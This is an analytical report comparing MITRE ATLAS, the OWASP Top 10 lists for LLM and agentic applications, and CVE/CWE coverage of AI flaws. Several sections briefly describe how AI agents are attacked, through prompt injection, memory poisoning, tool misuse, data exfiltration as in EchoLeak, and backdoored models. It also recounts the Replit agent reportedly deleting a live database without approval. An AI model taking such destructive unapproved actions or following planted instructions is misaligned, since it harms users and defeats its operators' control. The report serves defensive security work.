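The boundary between the catalogues is also blurring. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October 2026 release added techniques that target or use AI. The Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection and data theft through AI agents among them. A team that looks only at ATT&CK will now find some AI attacks there and might wrongly assume it has seen them all.

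ATT&CK is still much larger. Its section on business networks alone has 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, and entries for 178 groups of attackers and 842 pieces of software. MITRE's guide to the ATLAS data, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduced in April 2026, lists no equivalent entries for groups or software, so readers will learn much less from ATLAS about who is likely to attack a chatbot than about how someone might do it.

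### Reading the entry for prompt injection

The entry for prompt injection has the identifier AML.T0051, in which "AML" stands for adversarial machine learning and "T" for technique. Its three sub-techniques add the suffixes .000 for direct injection, .001 for indirect and .002 for triggered. In the triggered form, a user's action or an event, such as an incoming email, sets off the injection.

The ATLAS description of prompt injection explains what an attacker might gain from it: a foothold for later steps, a way past the model's defences, or the ability to issue commands that require special permissions. It doesn't give an example of a malicious prompt.

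The references field is empty, so the entry itself contains no evidence for the description. The number of references varies a great deal between entries. The jailbreak entry has 14, mostly to research papers.

The entry also lists when MITRE created it (25 October 2023) and last modified it (27 May 2026). MITRE modified a large share of the techniques on that same day in May, probably in a bulk edit, so the later date doesn't show that anyone reviewed the text on prompt injection.

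The platforms field lists the kinds of system the technique applies to, in this case "Generative AI" and "Agentic AI". The other values are "Predictive AI" and "Enterprise", which MITRE uses for steps such as phishing or stealing passwords. Another field gives the number of the matching ATT&CK technique, if there is one. The ATLAS entry for phishing refers to ATT&CK's T1566, but the July 2026 entry for prompt injection has no ATT&CK reference.

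Each technique is also linked to tactics and mitigations. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, lists prompt injection under the Execution tactic, although MITRE also describes it as a possible "initial access vector". One linked mitigation is AI telemetry logging, which records what the AI system does. These logs can help a team notice an attack or investigate it afterwards, but they don't stop the model from following planted instructions.

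### How strong is the evidence?

The remaining field, maturity, grades the evidence that a technique works. MITRE added it in September 2025, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defined three grades:

- Feasible: someone has shown that the technique works in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realised: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

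Before ATLAS added these grades, readers of the matrix could not quickly tell a laboratory result from a method that criminals were using. Users can now filter by grade on the ATLAS website. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, say this helps users prioritise between emerging and mature threats. This is an improvement because no company can defend against well over a hundred techniques at once.

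The grades also partly support NIST's observation that real attackers use fairly simple methods. In the July 2026 data, altering an input by hand to fool a model is graded "realised", but computing the best alteration with full knowledge of the model is only "demonstrated". Membership inference, which has a large research literature, is still "feasible". Model extraction and training data poisoning are both "realised".

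One problem with using the grades to set priorities is that a technique and its sub-techniques can have different grades. Prompt injection and its direct form are graded "realised", but its indirect and triggered forms are graded "demonstrated". Someone who filtered for realised sub-techniques would miss the form that EchoLeak used. That form probably matters most to a company whose assistant reads email from strangers.

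Some grades also look wrong. MITRE grades deepfake-assisted phishing as "feasible", the lowest grade, although its own description cites numerous frauds, including one that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. The grade may be a mistake or provisional, since the entry dates only from April 2026. MITRE might instead reserve "realised" for attacks on AI systems, whereas these fraudsters targeted people, but that seems less likely because it grades ordinary phishing, which also targets people, as "realised".

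A low grade can also mean that nobody has noticed the attacks, so whether a technique is graded "feasible" or "realised" depends partly on how visible the attacks are. An attacker who uses membership inference may only need to send a model ordinary-looking queries, and the people whose data leaks may never find out. But a company that loses money to a fraud usually knows about it and may report it.

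Finally, a single incident is enough for the top grade, so "realised" covers both a technique that one group used once and one that criminals use every day. It seems sensible to use the grades to decide what to look at first, but a team designing a product that will be in use for years should consider the "demonstrated" techniques as well.

MITRE and the Agent Incident Registry define "realised" differently. MITRE's definition requires an attacker and doesn't mention harm, while the registry's depends on harm, so counts of "realised" entries in the two catalogues can't be compared directly.

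### From 30 techniques to more than 100

ATLAS has grown quickly, especially since autumn 2025:

| Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (version 2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | None listed | 13 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| August 2026 | 16 | 170 including sub-techniques | | 35 | 57 |

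The launch figures come from MITRE (2021), and the November 2025 figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which quotes MITRE's change log. The August 2026 figures come from EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals, which attributes them to MITRE. EC-Council writes "170 techniques", but a copy of the May 2026 data from MITRE (2026) lists 101 techniques, so the 170 almost certainly includes sub-techniques. If so, the combined total of techniques and sub-techniques rose by about half in a year, from 112 to 170.

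Many of the additions to ATLAS concern AI agents. The September 2025 release added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about agents. MITRE developed them with Zenity, a company that sells security products for agents. The new techniques include planting instructions in an agent's memory to affect later conversations, changing an agent's configuration files, and using an agent's own tools to send data out. MITRE also renamed an older entry from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation".

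More techniques were added in early 2026. Zenity describes "AI Agent Clickbait", in which a web page lures an agent that browses for a user into clicking a link or running code. Another new technique is using an agent's tools to destroy data. In March MITRE added an entry on malicious tools that developers publish for agents to install, and graded it "realised" because someone had already used such a tool to steal users' emails. The July data has a new sub-technique for tampering with the templates that are packaged with a model and determine how its input is assembled. This can change the model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

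MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has begun publishing rapid reports on new cases, including an investigation of the open-source agent OpenClaw (MITRE (2026)). ATLAS covers agents much more thoroughly than NIST's taxonomy does.

The growth in entries doesn't measure growth in attacks, though. Some of it comes from describing known attacks in more detail. For example, MITRE has had an entry since 2021 for "cost harvesting", which means running up a victim's bill for AI services. In March 2026 it added three sub-techniques to it, all rated only "feasible". Other additions are ordinary hacking methods that an attacker might also use to reach an AI system, such as extracting passwords from a computer's memory.

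### The SesameOp case

The SesameOp case study (AML.CS0042) describes a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer. Zenity contributed the case study and based it on published research.

Once the backdoor is on a victim's system, it needs a way to receive commands. Attackers traditionally set up their own server for this, which defenders can identify and block. The SesameOp attackers instead used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants, to send commands to the backdoor and receive the results. To someone monitoring the network, the traffic looked like a company using a popular AI product. This gave the attackers covert access that they could keep for a long time and use for spying.

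ATLAS places the central step under the Command and Control tactic. No existing technique described the step well, so MITRE added a new one, "AI Service API". Case studies are supposed to improve the catalogue in this way, by turning the new part of a documented attack into an entry that others can look up.

The attackers used an AI service to relay messages, without needing to fool a model or exploit a flaw in one. ATLAS therefore covers more than attacks on AI systems, and a technique in it could be used against a company that has never built one. The most useful defence in such a case is probably to know which programs on the network have a legitimate reason to contact AI services.

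A case study can describe a real attack or an exercise by researchers, so the total of 57 isn't a count of attacks on real victims. Which cases are included also depends on what people choose to investigate, publish and submit.

### Failures without an attacker, and other gaps

The description of every tactic in ATLAS begins with "The adversary is". This suits a catalogue of attackers' methods, but it excludes many failures that look like attacks to the person affected. When the Replit agent reportedly deleted a company's database, the result was much like that of ATLAS's technique for destroying data through an agent's tools. The technique doesn't apply, because nobody was attacking. Some safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve deletions, would help in both cases, but a developer investigating accidents has no reason to look for them in a list of attacks.

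ATLAS has the same limit with hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. It has one technique for finding software packages that a model has invented and another for publishing malicious packages under those names. It has no technique for the hallucination itself, which can cause harm even when no one exploits it.

An ATLAS technique entry also has no field for how many attacks have used the method, how often it succeeds or how much damage it usually does. PromptRiskDB displays a "priority score" of 118 beside prompt injection, but MITRE's data contains no such score. To estimate the risk from a technique, a company has to combine ATLAS with other information, such as its own logs and its system's permissions.

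It would be hard to estimate reliably how often each technique is used, because many victims never detect an attack or don't report it, and researchers are more likely to publish methods that work than ones that fail. An estimate based on the available cases might be worse than none if readers took it for the true rate. But without estimates, a long list of techniques can make rare and common attacks look equally urgent, and the three maturity grades only partly correct this.

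## What is on OWASP's lists, and how is the ranking made?

MITRE doesn't rank the techniques in ATLAS, so a team with limited time has to decide which ones matter most. OWASP publishes short ranked lists for such teams. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications covers products built on large language models (LLMs), and a second list, from December 2025, covers agents. The entries are "risks", a broader category than techniques or vulnerabilities. They include methods of attack such as prompt injection, design mistakes, and harmful results such as the disclosure of sensitive information.

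### The Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August 2026. The previous one, called the 2025 edition, came out in November 2024.

| Place in 2026 | Place in 2025 | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through answers, logs, tool calls or even response times |
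| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The application lets the model do more than its task requires, so a bad output can cause damage |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Models, data or software from outside are faulty, or someone has tampered with them |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data used to train or adjust the model, or the documents it retrieves |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, slows the service or lets someone copy the model |
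| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | False but believable output misleads a person, a program or an agent |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Someone extracts instructions or tool descriptions that users should not see |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search that selects documents for the model has flaws, such as returning another customer's files |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it, for example by running it as code |

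Unbounded consumption rose four places, the most of any entry. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes a researcher explaining that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, each costing money. An attacker can exploit this, but an agent stuck in a loop can also run up the same bill by accident.

Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry. The entry now includes programs that automatically load links in a model's answer, which is how the data left Copilot in EchoLeak. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. A ranking shows only relative importance, so the fall doesn't mean that this risk has shrunk.

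The reshuffle also makes old labels ambiguous. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, notes that "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but now means unbounded consumption. A security report that uses the label without a year could send a developer to the wrong entry. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that OWASP's own main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August.

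### Excessive agency

Excessive agency is a weakness in the application around a model. It allows damaging actions to follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output, whatever made the model misbehave. The entry therefore covers accidents as well as attacks, which ATLAS does not. OWASP gives three root causes, and Respan gives an example of each:

- Excessive functionality: a tool can do more than the task requires. An assistant that only needs to read a mailbox uses a tool that can also send email.
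- Excessive permissions: the tool has access rights it doesn't need. A tool meant to read a database logs in with an account that can also change and delete records.
- Excessive autonomy: the application carries out a high-impact action without asking anyone to confirm it.

At least the last two seem to apply to the Replit agent, which was reportedly able to delete a live database without anyone's approval. OWASP recommends enforcing limits in ordinary code outside the model, where the same request always gets the same answer.

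In *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, Constantin (2026) reports Steve Wilson's advice to developers. Wilson founded the list, co-led the 2026 edition and also works for Exabeam, a security company. He recommends giving the model read-only tools where possible, running each request with the user's own limited permissions, putting a checkpoint with fixed rules between the model and other systems, and having a person approve actions that are hard to reverse.

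Not all of these measures would help in every case. In EchoLeak, Copilot could already access only what the employee could see, and it was meant to read email and files, so a strict rule about which web addresses an answer could contain would have helped more. For the Replit agent, either narrower permissions or human approval would probably have been enough.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to the whole approach. Maccherone told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security flaws, so restricting that agency could make the system less secure. Maccherone also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it anew on each run. The second point is a good argument against relying on a review before launch, but it has less force against limits on permissions, which hold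 whatever the agent does. A developer could also let an agent make repairs freely in a test copy of a system and still stop it from deleting customers' data.

The entry's rise from sixth to third probably reflects how companies now use AI. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), an article from a Japanese IT company, notes that OWASP added little to the entry's text and concludes that a previously described risk has now surfaced in practice.

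### The Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP published its list for agents on 9 December 2025. According to its announcement, more than 100 experts and practitioners contributed to the list, and a review board then evaluated it. The board included representatives of NIST, the European Commission and Britain's Alan Turing Institute (OWASP, 2025).

| Place | Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
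| 2 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| 3 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses, or lets someone else use, access rights beyond those intended |
| 4 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tools, models or other agents from outside are malicious or compromised |
| 5 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs harmful code |
| 6 | Memory and context poisoning | False or malicious information in the agent's memory affects later tasks |
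| 7 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents |
| 8 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
| 9 | Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent |
| 10 | Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose, with or without an attacker |

OWASP intends the LLM list for models that are components of an application, and the agentic list for models that act through tools and keep memories between sessions. It recommends reading both. The lists overlap more than Utter (2026) suggests in *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s*, which describes the division as one between the "model layer" and the "execution layer". Excessive agency, for example, is on the LLM list but mostly concerns what happens when an application carries out a model's output. An email with planted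 instructions could count as prompt injection on the LLM list and as goal hijack on the agentic list.

The agentic list includes cascading failures and insecure communication between agents, which have no close counterpart on the LLM list. These risks matter more as companies connect many agents. But OWASP's announcement mentions only research and expert review as the basis for the agentic list. OWASP did not weight a ranking by records of actual failures until eight months later, when it did so for the LLM list.

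### How OWASP combined votes and records

Earlier editions of the LLM list relied on the judgement of practitioners. For 2026, hundreds of practitioners again voted on which risks mattered most, but the project also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers, which are programs that assign each record to a category. The classifiers sorted the 6,639 records that had enough detail and left out the other 1,075, or about 14%.

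OWASP calls all of these records "incidents", but that is misleading, because vulnerability databases also list flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the records for one quarter. The project's leaders said they wanted to prevent one noisy year of data from overturning practitioners' judgement. According to ReversingLabs, they considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the records differed widely.

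A calculation with invented scores shows how a risk can stay first despite a low count. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 100 from the vote (V) and another from the records (R), and the combined score is

S = 0.75 × V + 0.25 × R

| Risk | Vote | Records | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 71.25 + 1.25 = 72.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 70 | 52.5 + 17.5 = 70 |
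| Misinformation | 20 | 90 | 15 + 22.5 = 37.5 |

Prompt injection stays first because its 25-point lead in the vote adds 18.75 points to its combined lead, while its 65-point deficit in the records subtracts only 16.25. In general, a risk ranks above another if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the records.

The weights can therefore decide the ranking. With these scores, sensitive information disclosure would move into first place if the records counted for 28% instead of 25%. If OWASP had reversed the weights, misinformation would come first with 72.5 points and prompt injection last of the three with 27.5.

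OWASP's actual calculation may differ from this one, but it probably wasn't a weighted average of each risk's places in the vote and the records. Prompt injection came first in the vote but eleventh or lower in the records, so its average would have been at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Any risk that came second or third in both would have beaten it. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote and the records fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. Averaging places would probably have put that risk first.

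### Where the votes and the records disagreed

The vote and the records also agreed closely on excessive agency. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, calls it the risk on which the two agree most clearly. Together they support its third place better than either would alone, although voters who had read about the same cases were not an entirely independent check.

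Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records, and finished seventh. OWASP says this is because wrong answers now do more damage when programs and agents act on them. In Invicti's example, an assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist in some code, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. If the assistant could also change the code, the mistake could do much more damage.

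That explains why misinformation is a serious risk, but not why the voters missed it. They may have been thinking of older chatbots, as Invicti suggests. Most were also security practitioners, who may see false answers as a quality problem for someone else to handle. A company that takes its priorities from this list should probably give misinformation more attention than seventh place suggests, especially if nobody checks its system's answers.

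Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on the records alone.

### Does good defence explain the low count for prompt injection?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". The reasoning is sound in principle. Vaccination, for example, can still be necessary after it has made a disease rare.

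The argument works here only if attackers attempt injection often, defences stop most attempts or prevent them from doing harm, and the stopped attempts leave few public records. The defences would also have to work much better against injection than against other risks. Otherwise, the counts for all risks would fall together and the order would stay the same.

The last condition is the hardest to accept. Practitioners ranked sensitive information disclosure second, and companies have spent money on preventing data leaks for decades. If worry leads to spending and spending leads to fewer records, that risk should also have a low count, but it ranked second in the records as well.

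The defences may also not be that effective. NIST considers no defence against indirect injection complete, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

Excessive agency, the lack of limits on what a fooled model can do, ranked high in the records, so many applications evidently don't have such limits. This weakens a reply OWASP could make, that injections succeed without causing incidents because good teams expect the model to be fooled and limit what it can do afterwards. If the records come mainly from less careful teams, those teams should also produce many records of injection.

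An attack that a filter blocks usually won't appear in any of the databases. But researchers report a flaw to vulnerability databases whether or not an attacker has exploited it, as they did with EchoLeak. Better defences would reduce these reports only if they made flaws rarer or harder to find.

The argument that defences keep the number of injection records low can be tested. Invicti describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so if the argument is right, products that accept such input should have more injection records than similar text-only products. Companies could also compare the number of injection attempts in their logs with the number that succeeded.

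The count could also be low without such success, for example because of under-reporting. Victims may not notice an attack, and a company that finds the flaw in its own hosted service can fix it without telling anyone. Under-reporting affects every risk on the list, so it explains the ranking only if injection is unusually easy to miss or conceal. That seems plausible for indirect injection, since a planted instruction is harder to notice than a false answer.

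The choice of databases could also have affected the order. Most misinformation records probably come from the database of AI harms, because a false answer doesn't usually count as a vulnerability, while most injection records probably come from the vulnerability databases. Their relative counts therefore depend partly on how many records each database contributes. If OWASP had added a second database of harms, misinformation would probably have risen further, even if models misled people no more often.

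The classifiers may also have made mistakes, but even a perfect classifier would have difficulty because one event can fit several entries. EchoLeak began with prompt injection, depended on improper output handling and ended in the disclosure of sensitive information. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that shows this overlap by arranging the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, conditions that make an attack worse in the middle and final effects at the centre. If the classifiers assigned each record to a single category and tended to choose the effect, they would have put many injections in other categories.

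The results fit that pattern fairly well. Misinformation and sensitive information disclosure, which are effects, ranked high in the records, while prompt injection, which is a method of attack, ranked low. OWASP could test this without much work by having people reread a sample of the records and count every case in which injection played a part. The sample should include some of the 1,075 records the classifiers couldn't sort, since one-sentence vulnerability records often omit how an attack works.

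The voters may also be overestimating prompt injection. They have ranked it first in every edition, including the original one, when Wilson says the risks were purely theoretical. Criminals may have easier ways to steal data. MITRE's grades lend this some support, since MITRE still graded indirect injection as only "demonstrated" in July 2026.

Defence probably explains part of the gap, but the way the records were sorted seems at least as likely to explain much of it. Prompt injection therefore ranks first because of practitioners' judgement, with little support from the records. That judgement is still reasonable, because any model that reads text from strangers has this weakness and nobody has a complete fix.

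The exact order may matter less to developers than it appears to, because many entries call for the same measures. Eric read the recommendations for all ten and counted six that amounted to limiting permissions, checking access outside the model or checking its output before use. A team that does these things well reduces the damage from an injection even if OWASP has misjudged how common injections are.

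## Can a flaw in an AI model get a CVE number or a CWE entry?

OWASP took many of its records from vulnerability databases, whose coverage of AI depends on which flaws get a CVE number. A flaw in an AI product can get one if an attacker can exploit it to breach the product's security. The number usually goes to a flaw in the application or framework around the model, and a flaw in the model alone often gets none.

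### How the CVE Program decides

When someone reports a flaw, the CNA first decides whether it is a vulnerability. The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also mentions "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The CNA should assign a number if it has reasonable evidence, the product is within its scope, and the flaw is public or soon will be. It then publishes a record that names an affected product, gives the type of flaw and links to a public source.

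One rule mentions AI by name. A CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or AI. Several rules written with ordinary software in mind also affect AI:

- Getting past a detector shouldn't count as exploiting a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect that specific pattern. Many evasion attacks on malware filters would fail this test.
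- A CNA may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to make it malicious. This could cover a model with a planted backdoor.
- Sometimes several products are vulnerable because they all rely on another product. If there is a safe way to use that product, each vulnerable one gets its own number. If there isn't, a single number covers them all.
- A CNA that still can't decide after an honest effort should assign a number, so that people can at least refer to the problem.

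On 18 February 2025 the CVE programme's AI working group published guidance in a blog post titled "CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities". The post didn't change the programme's rules, which only its board can amend. According to the January minutes of the CVE Board (2025), it was meant to share the group's recommendations and collect reactions, so that later formal guidance would surprise nobody. The CVE Board (2025) noted in February that new and revised CWE entries would help with the "grey areas".

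By October the working group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release AI products. It is meant to clarify when problems such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files should get a CVE number. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. The board discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, so the criteria were evidently still unsettled eight months after the blog post.

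### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI is the CNA for its own products, so it decides first whether a flaw in ChatGPT gets a CVE number. Its policy, published on 20 November 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), covers technical security flaws found outside the company's normal internal security work. The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, which OpenAI asks people to report through separate channels.

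Even within its scope, OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers only to flaws in software it distributes, such as an app that customers install. It generally doesn't reserve them for flaws on its servers. The flaw must also be exploitable and important.

Leaving out hallucinations fits the CVE definition fairly well, because a false answer doesn't usually give an attacker access to anything. Jailbreaks are less clear, because they violate a policy the developer has stated openly, but that policy usually covers what the model may say, not who may access which data. Some researchers use the term "vulnerability" more broadly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) lists jailbreaking, data poisoning, and content safety and bias together as AI vulnerabilities.

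Excluding server-side flaws probably removes more security information. ChatGPT runs mostly on OpenAI's servers, so a flaw in it like EchoLeak might never get a CVE number. Other companies do assign numbers to such flaws, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. In November 2026 Amazon published a CVE record for a flaw in Kiro Web, its hosted coding service. Crafted text repeated by an agent could run commands in a customer's environment. Customers did not need to take any action, according to the record, which is reproduced in *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer security response centre.

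The CVE rules clearly allow for some records of this kind, since they include a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services. They also recommend a number for any vulnerability that could cause significant harm, whether or not customers must act. OpenAI's word "generally" allows exceptions, so it could still follow this recommendation. If it refuses, a body higher in the programme can overrule it, but only on flaws that are already public, which excludes those that OpenAI's staff find and fix without telling anyone.

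### Should a model have its own number?

The chipmaker NVIDIA makes the most detailed case against numbering flaws in models. In NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. CVE numbers are for discrete, fixable weaknesses that break a security guarantee.
2. In most attacks the model works normally, computing an output from its parameters.
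3. All models share the susceptibility, so a number for one of them tells its users nothing they can act on.
4. The real fault, and the fix, are in the application or framework that exposes the model.

NVIDIA applies this reasoning to the main classes of attack. If someone copies a model by querying it, the application allowed too many queries or returned too much detail. If someone gets a chatbot to produce forbidden content, the application failed to detect or limit the malicious input. If a model file carries code that runs when a framework opens it, the fault is in the file format or the framework. This last case is the least controversial, since switching to a safe format removes the risk.

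A model can work normally and still have a security flaw, since ordinary programs with security flaws also execute exactly as written. The CVE definition covers behaviours that allow someone to violate a security policy, and CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* notes that most weaknesses involve insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. On that view, training can introduce a weakness just as programming can.

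NVIDIA compares a model to a database that runs a harmful query because a carelessly written application passed it on. However, a careful programmer can prevent the database attack but can only limit the damage from prompt injection.

Some fixes are made within the model. NVIDIA names differential privacy as a system-level protection for training data, but developers often apply it during training, which changes the model. Adversarial training also changes the model.

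Amazon's record for Kiro Web supports both sides. According to the record, the attack worked in combination with specific models, and five are given as examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Some models are therefore more susceptible than others, and knowing which ones could help other developers. But Amazon assigned the CVE number to Kiro Web and dealt with the problem itself, as NVIDIA would recommend. A developer who uses one of those models elsewhere would find the warning only by searching the text of records about other companies' products.

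Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA argued in 2023 that software must be secure by design and that AI is no exception. Spring's talk at the 2026 VulnCon conference was titled "AI Systems Are Software Systems". NVIDIA could accept that premise, but it doesn't settle what should get a CVE number. In StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?*, the presenter says a CISA post, apparently Lai and Spring's, recommends something like the CVE system for flaws in AI models. The presenter calls this "a pretty bad recommendation" because CVE records already create a lot of noise and AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs.

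Non-determinism is a weak objection. Some ordinary flaws also work only occasionally, for instance when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and they still get CVE numbers. A low success rate doesn't make an attack harmless either. If an attack works on 1% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The CVE Program would need a convention for how often an attack must work, and on how many attempts, before it counts.

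The worry about noise is more serious, because people can reword a jailbreak endlessly and a record for each wording would be useless. CNAs normally avoid such duplication by asking whether two flaws can be fixed independently. That works for code, but a developer who retrains a model often can't predict which wordings the new version will resist.

People who want these catalogues to cover AI models argue that some flaws currently go unrecorded. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE, CWE and the NVD suit static flaws in code but miss vulnerabilities that emerge from a model's behaviour, and calls for a global AI vulnerability database. Keller argues in *No CVE, no problem?* that security teams use CVE numbers to match warnings, scanners and patches from different companies, and that without an equivalent for AI, reporting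 is inconsistent and repairs are uneven. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* proposes building new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program instead. Keller's point holds even though Keller's employer, like Palo Alto Networks, sells security products.

The case for giving an AI model a CVE number is strongest when the model has been poisoned. Suppose someone adds a hidden backdoor to a copy of a popular model and uploads it. The framework that loads it has no flaw, and the remedy is to stop using that file, so users need a way to identify it. NVIDIA accepts that deliberately backdoored models may deserve a CVE number, though it often prefers checks on where a model came from. The CVE rules also allow such models to receive one.

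The main disagreement is about models that nobody has tampered with but that attackers can easily manipulate. Under the rule on shared components, whether a flaw in such a model gets its own CVE number depends on whether an application can use the model safely. An application that only summarises public web pages probably can, but an assistant like Copilot, which reads both strangers' emails and private files, probably can't. Under the rules, a CNA that is unsure should give each vulnerable product its own number, which is close to what companies do now. This makes sense for customers, who need to know which product to update, but is less helpful to the next developer who builds on the same model.

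### AVID's attempt to fill the gap

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts flaws in models and datasets whether or not they involve security. Contributors submit the flaws, and each flaw gets an identifier and a short description. Each vulnerability can have several reports, which are concrete examples of it.

Its taxonomy has two views. One sorts flaws by their effect on security, ethics or performance, and covers data poisoning, biased output and poor accuracy. The other sorts them by stage of development, from understanding the business problem to deployment.

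A 2025 report illustrates what this adds. It concerns a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The model rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. This bias matters even if nobody attacks the model, and CVE would almost certainly not record it. However, someone had pointed out the bias in a tweet in March 2022, and the model's documentation already listed it.

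AVID has recorded very little. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 13 public vulnerability entries from 2022, 27 from 2023 and none since, plus ten reports, two of them from 2025. They consider the project still active. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes an average of 174 new CVE records a day. At that rate, the CVE Program publishes as many records in about six hours as AVID's total of 40 vulnerabilities. With so few entries in AVID, a security team that found nothing there about a model could conclude almost nothing from the result.

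### CWE's four AI weaknesses

A CVE record should also identify the type of weakness that caused the flaw, usually with a CWE entry. According to Cisco, the public can propose CWE entries for AI, and a working group decides which proposals fit and writes them up.

In April 2026, CWE version 4.20 introduced a view, or selection of entries, for AI products. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue. Thirteen are general software weaknesses that often appear in AI products, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to do something. The other four are specific to AI:

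| Entry | The mistake | Published | Can a CVE record use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1039 | A recognition system doesn't properly handle inputs altered to fool it | 2018 | Yes, after careful review |
| CWE-1426 | A product doesn't adequately check a generative model's output | 2024 | CWE discouraged this as of April 2025 |
| CWE-1427 | A product builds prompts so that the model can't tell outside text from the developer's instructions | 2024 | Yes |
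| CWE-1434 | A product runs a generative model with settings that cause too many errors | 2025 | Yes |

CWE-1039 covers evasion attacks. CWE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* recommends adversarial training, combining several models, and passing uncertain cases to a person. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-26644* describes a real instance in Windows Hello, which lets people log in to a computer with their face or fingerprint. An attacker with local access could fool it with manipulated input. The flaw got its number as a vulnerability in Windows, so a recognition error can qualify for a CVE number when a product relies on recognition for security. Only three CVE records appear under CWE-1039 in cve.yack.one's *Automated Recognition Mechanism with Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations*, despite the large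 research literature on evasion.

CWE-1426, *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, covers software that doesn't properly check what a model produces. In the entry's example, a chat program checked the user's input but not the model's output, so the output could run as code in the user's browser. The entry advises developers to treat all model output as untrusted and to process it without special privileges.

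CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", is the entry for prompt injection. Its advice includes validating input and testing with known attacks. The term "neutralization" comes from older injection flaws that programmers can reliably prevent, so it overstates how well they can prevent prompt injection.

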